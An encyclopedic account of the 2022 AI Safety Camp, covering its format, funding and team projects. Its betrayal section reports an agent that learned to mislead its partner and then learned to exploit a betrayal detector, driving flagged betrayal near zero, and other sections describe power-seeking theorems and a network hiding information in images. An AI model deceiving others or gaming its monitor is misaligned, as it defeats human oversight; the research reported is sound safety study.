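# AI Safety Camp 6: the online research camp of 2022, its projects and its results

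## How the 2022 camp was organised and who took part

AI Safety Camp is a non-profit programme in which applicants form small teams and work part-time for a few months on an open research problem in AI safety. Volunteers started it in 2018. Much of the work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The organisers' wider aim is to reduce the risk that advanced AI destroys human society. The sixth camp ran online from January to early June 2022.

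David Kristoffersson made the idea public in February 2018, when he posted a proposal for a research camp on LessWrong, a forum where a good deal of alignment research first appears. According to LessWrong's index page, *AI Safety Camp*, the first camp had taken place by June and the organisers were announcing a second. Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, initiated the programme. The early camps met in person, the third in a Spanish hotel. The fourth moved online at short notice because of COVID-19, and the fifth and sixth were also online.

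### From participants' topics to mentors' problems

Remmelt Ellen, the camp's programme coordinator, described how the format had changed in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an assessment of the programme by independent alignment researcher Charlie Steiner. At the first camp, people who already knew the field submitted their own proposals and formed teams around a topic. Later camps admitted people who had thought less about what to work on. Their teams usually chose a topic first and then approached someone from a list of outside researchers willing to mentor them. At most a few teams per camp found a suitable mentor. In 2022 the organisers reversed the order, so that each mentor picked an open problem and people then applied to work on it.

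Ellen said the purpose was to serve the mentors better. Steiner suspected another reason, which was that some earlier teams had picked poor projects and run into trouble. The two explanations could both be true, and the call for applications lends some support to Steiner's. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (Adam Shimi, 2021) addressed people who were convinced that alignment mattered and wanted to work on it, but who did not yet feel they had the "research taste" to choose a problem for themselves, as the older format would have required.

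It was less clear whether the new arrangement would produce better research. Steiner had interviewed participants and mentors from earlier editions, but none from 2022, and was surprised by how little the mentoring had mattered to them. Most mentors could not put in many hours. They dropped in occasionally and proofread the final report, while the participants made the decisions. A mentor might set a better problem, but the team might care less about it, and Steiner did not think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

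Ellen's reply conceded part of this. Ellen thought that in the short run a mentor and a team would produce more by working separately on different topics than by working together. Ellen was very uncertain about the effect over the following decades, but leaned slightly towards thinking that the 2022 level of mentoring was better than quick comments on a team's first proposal and last draft. Ellen added that a team working closely with an established researcher was less likely to change the field's basic assumptions. These are all a coordinator's guesses, made while the camp was still running or had only just ended. A firmer observation in the same comment is that half or more of the 2022 teams ended up exploring angles their mentors had not planned, so the mentors influenced the start of the work more than its later direction.

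A participant in the 2022 camp, commenting under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), recalled that established mentors had proposed the 2022 projects and said this was not the case at the 2024 camp. By then the organisers had moved to "research leads", who bring a project and work on it as part of the team.

### Hours, dates and admission

The call asked for one hour on a normal workday and seven hours on each day of a weekend sprint, when a team would work together intensively. The organisers also scheduled talks and discussions on the basic ideas of the field, how alignment research works, and where to find a job or funding. Shimi named John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo among the mentors. Not every project required advanced mathematics. Some called for unusual skills, such as evolutionary genetics or history. Others required no particular skills,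 and Shimi encouraged people without a technical background to apply for those and learn as they went.

Sources differ slightly on when the camp ended. The dates are January to May in the call and early January to early June in Ellen's account, and one team's final presentation is dated June 2022. Ellen's dates include the first weeks of onboarding and the closing discussions of each team's next steps, which may explain the difference.

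A participant who kept to the schedule would have worked about 175 hours, a little more than four full-time weeks. This estimate counts one hour on each of the roughly 105 workdays from early January to early June, plus 14 hours for each two-day sprint. It assumes one sprint a month, because the call does not give the number. The estimate is probably generous, since Steiner put the work at a camp at about a hundred hours. On either figure, a team of three or four had less time in total than one researcher has in half a year.

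Ellen expected participants to study AI safety on their own before applying, and the organisers did not teach a course. By 2022 other programmes were already introducing newcomers to the subject. The organisers expected less prior study from applicants in less usual disciplines, and helped individuals catch up where they could. They did this because Ellen thought most people in the field had similar backgrounds, largely in science and engineering and in Western countries, and so were likely to share blind spots.

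The organisers did not grade anyone either. In the camp's early days they had discussed assessing participants so that they could recommend the best to senior researchers, but they decided against it because they feared that people would feel watched and start competing to display their own work. Ellen also doubted that the organisers could have judged performance across such varied problems. The 2022 camp therefore left no official ranking of its teams or members, and comparisons have to rely on what they published.

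### Applicants, participants and money

The camp received 229 applications to join a team in 2022, as Linsefors and Ellen reported in *Funding case* (2023), an appeal for donations to a later camp. The totals for the next two years were similar (219 and 222). They wrote that reading these applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and that reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant suited a project that called for specific skills. This was hard to avoid under the 2022 format, because people applied to work on particular problems that someone outside the organising team had devised.

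No source gives the number admitted in 2022, but it can be roughly estimated at 46, or about one applicant in five. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a study by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin that the organisers commissioned, followed 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and put the fourth at 32 people. The six teams of the fifth camp listed 23 members, which leaves 46 for the sixth. This assumes that the study tracked everyone who took part and that the fifth camp's lists were complete, so the true number could well be quite different.

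The participants from earlier camps whom Steiner interviewed had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years. They had good technical skills but little research experience, much like new doctoral students. Some of the 2022 participants did not fit this description. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist with a doctorate in an older branch of AI, joined at 61 to work on a tabletop game. He wrote in a comment under Steiner's post that the aim had been mostly to learn and to meet people in the field.

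The organisers had more money than in previous years. Ellen later wrote on the crowdfunding site Manifund that the third and fourth camps were the lowest in quality and that both had run on very small budgets. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and $35,000 from a source that Ellen abbreviates as SFP. The larger grant appears in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) list of awards as support for "a virtual and physical camp" at which selected applicants would test their fit for safety research. The fifth camp was ending by then, so much of this money probably went to the 2022 online camp and to an in-person edition the organisers planned for that autumn.

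The amounts listed in the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* entry add up to $600,000 in funding from the camp's founding to July 2022: $290,000 from the Future Fund, $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds (the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund) and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of these amounts is a budget for the sixth edition alone. The Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed the organisers froze $255,000 in case its creditors demanded the money back.

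### The teams

At least seven teams that started projects in 2022 published work. The table lists them and an eighth team, formed a year earlier, that worked on decisions with several objectives.

| Problem | Mentor | Known members | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints from selection (subteam on modularity) | John Wentworth | Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin, Callum McDougall | Series of posts on why evolved and trained systems split into parts, from April 2022 |
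| Semantic side-effect minimisation | – | Fabian Schimpf, Lukas Fluri | Post on open problems in preventing unwanted side effects, May 2022 |
| Learning and penalising betrayal | – | – | Slides on three test environments for deceptive agents, June 2022 |
| Pipeline for measuring misalignment | Beth Barnes | Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe | Survey on how people think moral disagreements should be settled, June 2022; later a workshop paper |
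| Language models as tools for alignment research | Kyle and Laria (first names only) | Jan Kirchner, Jacques Thibodeau; also Logan Smith and "janus" | Survey of alignment researchers' working habits and an overview of the field's literature, March to December 2022 |
| Impact of memetics on alignment | – | Harriet Farlow, Nate Rush, Claudio Ceruti | Three posts on imitation and the spread of ideas, May and June 2022 |
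| Tabletop role-playing game | Daniel Kokotajlo (whose idea it was) | Karl von Wendt and others | *The Treacherous Turn*, a game about an AI takeover, announced in November 2022 |
| Multi-objective decision-making (from the fifth camp) | Peter Vamplew | Robert Klassert, Roland Pihlakas, Ben Smith | Post on sets of objectives for an AI agent; journal article |

The table is almost certainly incomplete. Over its first eight editions the camp had 251 participants in 74 teams, or about 3.4 per team. If the 2022 camp had about 46 participants and teams of the usual size, it would have had thirteen or fourteen teams, nearly twice as many as the table shows for that year. The modularity group was part of a larger team on "constraints from selection". The betrayal team is the least well documented in the table, because the slides of *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* (2022) include neither its members'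 names nor the camp's.

Most, but not all, of the eight problems were technical. Von Wendt called the game the "non-serious" topic on the agenda, and the team studying moral disagreement surveyed people, while most other teams worked on theory or built software. None of the problems was about law or public policy, although the call had invited people who hoped to do policy work alongside alignment researchers.

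Some participants also worked outside their teams. Kirchner, who worked on language models, developed an idea with von Wendt from the game team. Two posts also grew out of the camp that were not part of any team's project. Kirchner wrote one on how to infer what someone values from preferences that are not fully consistent, and Jan Czechowski wrote the other, a case study of a neural network that learned to hide information inside the images it produced.

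The multi-objective team's work spanned three editions of the camp. Klassert, Pihlakas and Smith formed the team at the fifth camp, in 2021, with Vamplew as their mentor. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and asked what an agent should do when it has several rewards that conflict. The rewards might represent different people's interests, or different moral principles held by one person.

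The simplest method is to add the scores together, but an agent that does so will accept a terrible result on one objective if it gains enough on another. A lexicographic method strictly ranks the objectives, and a lower one counts only once the agent has satisfied those above it. The team looked for something in between, which they called soft maximin. Their agent weighs all the objectives but penalises an action heavily for doing badly on any one of them, much as people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. In a small simulated test called BreakableBottles, one version did better across a range of penalty sizes than the leading lexicographic method, which Vamplew and colleagues had published earlier in 2021. The team had tried soft maximin only in simple environments by then, and they named more complex scenarios with more competing objectives as the next step.

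The team kept publishing after the fifth camp ended. A review of why multiple objectives might matter for AI safety appeared in September 2021, two months before applications for the 2022 camp opened. The organisers credit a later post, on which objectives a multi-objective agent should have, to the sixth edition. They credit the article on soft maximin in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* to the seventh, though in the summer of 2021 the team was already planning to submit to that journal. Both pieces continue a project from the fifth camp and provide little evidence of what the 2022 format made possible.

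## Projects on trained agents: modularity, side effects, power-seeking and betrayal

The modularity team, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall, wanted to know what evolution does, and genetic algorithms don't, that makes living things modular. A modular system is made of parts that interact a lot within themselves but little with each other. People, for example, have a separate heart and liver rather than one organ that does both jobs. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution by generating many candidate neural networks, keeping those that do best at a task and copying them with random changes. In the resulting networks, however, almost everything is usually connected to everything else.

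Their mentor, John Wentworth, had already raised the question as part of a search for selection theorems, which are theorems about what internal structure a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. The question bears on AI safety indirectly. A modular network should be easier to understand, and if an agent's goal sat in its own module, engineers might locate it and hold it fixed while the rest of the system kept learning. The team offered this last idea as an illustration and highly doubted that it would work.

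### Measuring modularity

Biologists usually measure modularity with a score called Q, which they borrowed from the study of graphs (sets of nodes joined by connections). In its simplest form it is

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A(v,w) − k(v)k(w)/2m] δ(v,w)

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes v and w. A(v,w) is the number of connections between them, k(v) is the total number of connections v has, and m is the total in the network. k(v)k(w)/2m is roughly the number of connections expected between v and w by chance. The last factor, δ(v,w), is 1 if both nodes belong to the same module and 0 otherwise, so Q rises when modules have more internal connections than expected by chance. A network divided into two equal modules with no connections between them scores 0.5, and any network treated as one module scores 0.

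Researchers look for the division into modules that gives the highest Q. Even a random network can score above zero this way, so they then normalise:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Here Qrand is the average score of networks with randomly placed connections, and Qmax is the highest possible score for a network whose nodes have the same numbers of connections. A typical random network has a Qm near 0, and a network that is as modular as possible has a Qm of 1.

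The team used this measure, Q, for lack of a better one. They objected that neural networks are not weighted graphs. To compute Q, a researcher must first turn the network into a graph, for example by treating the size of each parameter as the strength of a connection, and no method seemed clearly right. Two strong connections may also cancel each other out, so that no information passes, but they still count as strong connections in Q.

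### The retina experiment

The leading explanation for modularity in the biological literature is modularly varying goals, which are tasks that change over time but keep the same subtasks. For example, if the climate gets colder but the terrain stays the same, a species with a separate system for regulating temperature can adapt that system without changing its muscles. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published in 2005. They evolved tiny neural networks to read a "retina" four pixels wide and two high, where certain patterns on the left counted as L and certain patterns on the right as R. When the goal was always "L and R", the networks were not modular. When the goal switched between "L and R" and "L or R" every few training cycles, Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined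 the two answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal switched.

Bushnaq, Griffin and McDougall tried to reproduce this and could not. Their networks were not modular under either the fixed or the alternating goal, whichever mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies they tried. This counts against the original claim, though less than an exact replication would. The team chose the parents of each generation by a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon had used, and they skipped the other half of the 2005 paper, on evolving logic circuits. They argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in nature should survive small changes of method. That is a fair point about nature, but it doesn't settle whether the 2005 result holds in its original set-up.

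The failure also exposed a gap in the team's theory. They had called a change of goal modular if one network solves the old goal perfectly, another solves the new one perfectly, and the two differ only in the parameters of a single submodule. If that submodule holds a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the change means searching a tenth as many dimensions, so modular networks should adapt faster and outcompete others. A reader pointed out that this definition is too broad. If a network needs only 10% of its parameters for a task, it can switch from any goal to any other by changing that 10% and leaving the unused 90% as it was. The team agreed. They had also overlooked the possibility that a non-modular network might, by chance, need an even smaller change than the modular one.

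A 2013 experiment by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson helped them see why this mattered. It used nearly the same retina task with a fixed goal, but penalized some networks for their connections. The penalized networks became modular. When the experimenters switched the goal once, from "and" to "or", these networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones. Bushnaq, Griffin and McDougall inferred that modular networks are good at handling unfamiliar changes. Switching back and forth between the same two goals instead rewards a network tuned to that one switch, and a non-modular network may be better tuned to it than any modular one.

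This explanation would account for both results, but the team recognised that their algorithm might simply have been unable to find modular solutions at all. The explanation also fits poorly with another finding from 2013, that networks became even more modular when the experimenters combined alternating goals with connection costs.

To test their explanation, the team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set that shares the same subtasks, and almost never repeating one. A network could not adapt to a particular switch between goals, so modular designs should do better, unless training failed to converge. In a version for modern image-recognition networks, the network reads two handwritten digits, M1 and M2, and must output a × M1 + b × M2. The experimenter changes a and b from time to time without giving them to the network, which has to infer them from its errors. Every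 goal requires reading both digits, and only the arithmetic changes.

### From experiments to a new definition

The team posted this account on 4 April 2022, after about ten weeks of part-time work, together with a survey of rival explanations from biology. One is that specialisation favours modules even in a stable environment, because an organism can then improve one function without damaging others. The team doubted another explanation, that some useful adaptations are impossible without modules, because tangled networks solve the tasks that researchers set them. They took connection costs more seriously, but noted that signalling molecules in bacteria do not seem to face such costs. They found an explanation based on distance more convincing. Cells interact mostly with their neighbours, so a group that has to cooperate closely stays small and in one place.

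By the third post the team had more theories than results, because only one member was writing code for experiments. So they published ten experiments for others to run. One was to repeat the logic-circuit half of the 2005 paper, for which Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it. Others would test whether networks become more modular as they grow, whether noise in the input encourages modules, and whether it matters if one subtask depends on the result of another.

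The same post reported that two common ways of turning a network into a graph gave very different results, and that one could indicate significant modularity where the other indicated none. Daniel Filan, who had earlier reported modularity in modern networks, had met the same problem. When Filan repeated the experiments with a different measure, the networks were no more modular than chance would produce. Experiments on the causes of modularity are hard to interpret if the choice of measure can decide the result, and the team's next post was about finding a better measure.

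They looked to information theory, where the natural candidate was mutual information, the number of bits that two parts of a network have in common. But parts can share information without exchanging any. Suppose one part of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another separately counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts will rise and fall together even though neither part sends the other anything. Subtracting the information that both parts could have got from the input creates the opposite problem, because the measure can then miss real exchanges. Suppose one part divides the input number by three and a second part adds the result to the original number. The second part uses what the first sends, but the subtraction gives zero because in principle the input already determines everything.

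To solve this, the team proposed setting the first part to values it normally takes, but at the wrong moments, so that its signal no longer followed from the input, and measuring how the second part responded. In the formula for mutual information, they would replace the probability of a response c given a signal b with the probability of c when they force the signal to be b. To find modules, they would compare every way of cutting the network in two and choose the cut across which the least information passes. The modularity score would be the average information passing across all cuts divided by this minimum.

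The proposal was not yet a usable tool. The team had tried the measure only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. Computing the score exactly would be infeasible for a real network, though they suggested sampling the cuts. As defined, the score also has no finite value for two halves that exchange nothing, which is the clearest case of modularity. After advice from Quintin Pope, the team had begun to doubt whether individual neurons were the right units to sort into modules.

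The three published the last post, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, on 27 August 2022. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its error reaches a low point, and the "basin" around that point is broad if the parameters can change somewhat without raising the error much. Many researchers suspect that solutions in broad basins work better on new data. The team expected modular solutions to have broader basins, and their early retina experiments supported this. Close to the low point, the error curves upwards steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the number and size of the independent features inside the network determine the breadth of the basin. A network with fewer independent features than parameters has directions in which the error does not change at all. The conclusion relies on a second-order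 approximation, so it is more accurate near the low point than farther away.

The team never found the theorem it was looking for, but it continued the project after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), according to the introduction to the collected posts, *Selection Theorems*.

### Side effects

Fabian Schimpf and Lukas Fluri worked on side effects, unwanted changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that are not part of its objective. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to steer around a vase in its path. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so a common approach is to add a general penalty for changing the world.

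It is hard to define what counts as a change. If the designers compare the world with its starting state, the robot is also penalized for changes that people make, so it has a reason to stop them. If they compare it with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the robot may undo its own good work. For example, it could collect a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the robot had done nothing.

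A team at the first camp wrote software for studying side effects in simple grid worlds. Schimpf and Fluri's only known output is their post on open problems, which LessWrong's index of camp posts dates to 6 May 2022, about a month before the camp closed.

### Power-seeking when an agent cannot see everything

Another project concerned power-seeking theorems, which show that for most possible goals in a given class of environments, the best policy keeps many options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the original results for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and always knows which one it is in. The argument relies on symmetry. If turning left leads to one final outcome and turning right leads to a choice between two, the best outcome lies to the right in four of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes. An agent with a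 randomly chosen goal will therefore tend to turn right, whatever the outcomes are.

Real agents rarely know the exact state of the world. In a partly observed problem, the agent receives only observations, which may fit several states. It therefore usually works with beliefs, which a course lecture at MIT (2026) defines as probability distributions over states. After each action, the agent works out how likely each state has become, then corrects these probabilities using what it observes. Because the agent always knows its own belief, beliefs can serve as the states of a new, fully observed problem.

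A set of notes applies this to a small example with nine states, six of them final, and two actions, left and right. The agent never observes anything informative, so its beliefs depend only on its actions, and random moves between states become deterministic moves between beliefs. The value of a belief is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it covers, so an agent that thinks two states equally likely expects the average of their rewards. This preserves the structure behind the original argument, whose theorems are about which of several weighted sums is largest. Using a theorem from an unpublished draft by Alexander Turner, the notes conclude that power-seeking follows here too.

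The example shows that an agent can be completely blind to its surroundings and still do best, for most goals, by keeping its options open. It is a single case, and its designer built in the symmetry the result needs. Such symmetry is harder to find when the agent cannot see, because swapping two outcomes must also match up the probabilities of reaching them. The agent also reasons perfectly, as in the original theorems. Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems seldom find the best policy, and Turner's later work moved away from assuming that agents do. A 2022 team probably wrote the notes, but this is unconfirmed because they carry no names or date and do not mention the camp.

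### Betrayal

Stuart Armstrong proposed the betrayal project in *AI learns betrayal and how to avoid it* (2021). He wanted to train agents in XLand, a large collection of simulated games from Google DeepMind, until they learned to cooperate and communicate and then to mislead each other. Once the agents had the concept of betrayal, researchers would try to make them value avoiding it. The camp team built much smaller environments and planned three of them.

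In the first, agents with different incentives choose partners in a grid world and signal their intentions. Betrayal means acting against the signal. By the final presentation in June, the team had postponed this one. The slides of *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* give the reason as "too busy/ unexpectedly hard", with full-time work planned for the summer.

Another was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do badly if both defect. The payoffs change each round, and each player knows only their own. The slides give a two-round example, and the last row below adds to it a betrayal calculated from the same payoff tables.

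| What the players do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in both rounds | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| They take turns: player 1 defects in round 1, player 2 in round 2 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Player 1 defects in round 1 as agreed, then again in round 2 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The players benefit from taking turns defecting because defecting is worth most to player 1 in the first round (9 points) and to player 2 in the second (10 points). Since neither can see the other's payoffs, they have to negotiate to discover this. Player 1 then has a reason to break the deal, because defecting again in round 2 gains it one point and there is no third round in which player 2 could retaliate. Player 2 loses six points, so their combined score is lower than if they had never made an agreement. According to the slides, whoever was building this environment "got stuck" and turned to selection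 theorems, the modularity team's subject.

Only the remaining environment, then in late development, led to a paper. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) describes its design and first results. Nikiforos Pittaras, of the University of Athens, lists the work under the 2022 camp on a personal page, *AI Safety Activities*. Pittaras thanked Tim Farrelly and Quintin Pope for their feedback through the camp.

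Each agent in this game looks for food in its own small world but can see only the other agents' worlds, so the agents depend on each other for directions. Food that nobody finds moves to a random place in a random world in the next round, so an agent that sends another to the wrong spot may get the food itself later. But an agent that misses a meal grows hungrier, and hunger garbles the messages it sends, so an agent that starves its partner by lying soon receives worse directions.

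"Alice" learned by trial and error over 100,000 steps, while "Bob" followed a fixed rule of honesty, each in a world of five squares. Pittaras counted a message as betrayal if the square it most strongly indicated held no food, judging the message as it was before hunger distorted it. Alice betrayed Bob more often as training went on, and came to earn more than he did. This count includes mistakes as well as lies, but mistakes alone would probably have become rarer as Alice learned. Bob was also easy to betray because his fixed rule kept him from learning to distrust Alice.

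Pittaras then trained a small neural network to predict which of Alice's moves were betrayals. It learned from 500 more games played by the trained Alice, which yielded 4,982 examples with 33 recorded features each, such as hunger, rewards and messages sent. The network scored 68.35% on macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising betrayals and honest moves. Guessing by probability scored 49.36%, so the network was clearly better than chance but still too unreliable to monitor an agent.

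The last step was to penalise betrayal during training by subtracting from the agent's reward whenever the detector flagged likely betrayal. This had not worked by October 2022, when Pittaras released the paper. Agents learned to exploit the detector and bring their betrayal scores close to zero. Pittaras, who suspected that the 33 features did not capture deception precisely enough, presented the work as a poster at the machine learning safety workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, and planned a larger detector that would assess sequences of moves and ignore features the agent could exploit.

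## Projects on moral views, research tools and public understanding

### Whose values an AI should follow

Pittaras could define betrayal with a simple rule, but for many moral questions people don't agree on any rule. Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe, mentored by Beth Barnes, asked whether people who disagree about such questions might still agree on how to settle them. They called a procedure for settling them, such as a vote, a debate between experts or a long period of thought, a reflection mechanism.

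One reason to aim an AI at such a mechanism is that people's present opinions may be wrong, and a powerful AI that enforced them could make the errors permanent. An AI built to follow respectable European opinion in 1700 might have defended slavery indefinitely. Rival groups could also fight over whose opinions an AI enforces. A group that expects an AI to enforce its opponents' beliefs has a reason to build one first, even if that means neglecting safety, whereas a group that trusts the mechanism can wait. However, choosing a mechanism is itself a value judgement, and two mechanisms may reach opposite conclusions.

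The team published its first survey on 22 June 2022. About 1,000 people in the United States answered it through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The survey service Positly recruited them and checked that they were paying attention, but they were not a representative sample. As expected, they disagreed about morality. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. About 15% strongly agreed that it is immoral to stop people crossing a country's border, and about 28% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said that strong scientific evidence of consciousness in the fetus would not change their view. However, the team chose which hypothetical facts to ask about and may have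 missed the ones on which people's beliefs depend.

Respondents then rated seven endings to a sentence that began "A good social policy". In four of them the policy comes from an elected body, from world-class experts, from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, or from thinking about the issue for a very long time. In the others it maximises happiness, has most people's consent, or has the agreement of the respondent's friends and family. Respondents rated each ending under four conditions:

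- with no setting described
- in a future society where everyone is well-meaning, highly educated and smarter than anyone alive today
- in the same society, when the mechanism reaches the opposite of the respondent's own view
- in the same society, when it reaches the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion

In the first condition, people on average agreed with all seven mechanisms, though only slightly with experts and with friends and family. Agreement was higher in the ideal society condition, lower when the result was unwelcome, and lower still when the unwelcome result was about abortion. Even then, people on average agreed with every mechanism except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular when people had to name a favourite. In the workshop paper that followed, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), the team took this as evidence that people may support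 aligning AI to a reflection procedure.

The answers suggest that someone can approve of a procedure and dislike its result, but they don't show that people agree on the results or would accept a real defeat. Respondents endorsed several mechanisms at once, and these can conflict, for example when experts recommend something that most voters reject. Most respondents also expected the mechanisms to end up somewhat closer to their own view, which cannot be true of both sides on abortion. The more they expected this, the more they tended to approve, although the correlations were all below 0.5. The description of the ideal society probably also raised approval, because a respondent who hears that wiser and kinder people have considered every perspective has a good reason to think that those people know better.

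In a second survey, published in October 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to overturn their earlier result. Reversing the order of the answers made little difference, as did asking how good the policy would be instead of whether people agreed. A reminder to answer truthfully had no clear effect. Agreement fell when the question spelled out that the mechanism would contradict the respondent's view on abortion, when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the respondent's, and when the question reminded people that decision-makers have flaws.

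The largest problem for the original idea appeared when the team changed a few words in its description of the ideal society to make all the decision-makers benevolent AIs. Agreement was much lower than when the decision-makers were humans with the same virtues. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe concluded that people seem willing to hand power to a mechanism as long as they think trustworthy humans control it. This matters because the first survey had not mentioned AI, so it supported aligning AI to a mechanism only indirectly.

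A third survey, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target: Attitudes on "near-term" AI* (2023), asked about AI directly. Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee, all smarter than people and very good at following the intent of their instructions. It took five trial runs before participants understood the descriptions, judging by their examples of what these systems could do. Another 1,000 Americans then judged five possible sources for the instructions, saying which an AI should follow and which AI they would trust.

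Following the wishes of the company that built the AI did very badly, especially on trust. Following its users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, whose advice would affect everyone. The option that did best across the settings was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed best for society.

This is hard to reconcile with the second survey, where the winning option leaves the most to the AI's judgement. *Aligned with who?*, a forum post about the results, suggested that the difference might be noise, or might have arisen because the second survey described a world in which AIs make all the decisions. Another possible explanation is the wording. Hardly anyone opposes the "best societal outcome", and respondents may have endorsed that goal without thinking much about who would interpret it.

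None of the three surveys had people use a mechanism and live with the result. Later research has come closer. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, spent a median of 15 minutes describing values that should guide an AI and comparing them. Their answers produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links, which gave usable guidance even on abortion. An AI that helps people deliberate may also distort the outcome. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites findings that summaries by language models under-represent minority views and depend on the order in which the model receives contributions.

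Jan Kirchner, from the language-model team, approached human values more mathematically in a personal post, *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences* (2022). A utility function gives each option a number, so that a person prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways. A natural plan for steering an AI is to find each person's utility function, combine these functions and have the AI maximise the result.

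Real preferences often fail one of the consistency conditions, transitivity. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No numbers fit all three choices, because tea would have to score higher than itself. A standard way round this is to treat choices as noisy evidence and look for the numbers that make them most likely, using

P(M over L) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(M) − u(L)))

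Suppose the same person also chooses each of these drinks over water three times out of four. The best fit then gives tea, coffee and juice equal utility, about 1.1 above water. The preferences are circular only among drinks of similar value, so the method can treat those drinks as equal and still rank water last. Engineers use the same formula when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

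### Mapping alignment research

Kirchner's own team, with Jacques Thibodeau, Logan Smith and the pseudonymous "janus", wanted to build language-model tools to speed up alignment research. The team wanted to learn which tools were useful before much more powerful models arrived, and on 22 March 2022 it posted a survey asking researchers how they worked.

Thibodeau (2022) published the answers in December in *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. Some also wrote code or analysed data. Because so much of the work involved text, software that searched and summarised it had an obvious use. Respondents had volunteered by answering a forum post, so the results probably over-represent people who use forums.

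A more basic objection to projects like this is that people who build research tools often have little experience of the hardest alignment problems and may speed up the wrong work. Asking researchers first was a sensible precaution. It could show how they spent their time, but not which part of it led to progress.

The team also collected the field's literature. The dataset and its analysis appeared in June 2022 in *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) and in a shorter forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. Two of the co-authors, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds of the alignment company Conjecture, are evidently the "Kyle and Laria" who mentored the team.

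The team gathered about 6,000 texts on alignment. These included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated site for alignment researchers), 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews. The rest came from books, wikis, a newsletter and reports. For comparison, the team added about 28,000 posts from LessWrong, 1,679 papers on related subjects and 1,000 on quantum physics.

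Kirchner and colleagues analysed only the articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv. The number published there each year grew from fewer than 20 to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022. Most authors had written fewer than five articles, but six had written more than 60 each.

To find subfields, the team ran each text's title and abstract through SPECTER, a model that turns a scientific paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar subjects. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. They then applied k-means clustering, which divides texts into a chosen number of groups so that each text is closest to the average of its own group. They chose five groups, looked at who published most in each, and then named them.

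| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Most frequent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
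| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical questions | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the paper's counts for the two sources add up to 2,845. The three more theoretical clusters (foundations, governance and values) appeared mostly on the forum, and the two applied ones mostly on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues admitted that the number of clusters was partly a subjective choice, and that two texts with similar wording may use different methods. The clusters are therefore more useful for introducing newcomers to the field than as evidence of how it is divided.

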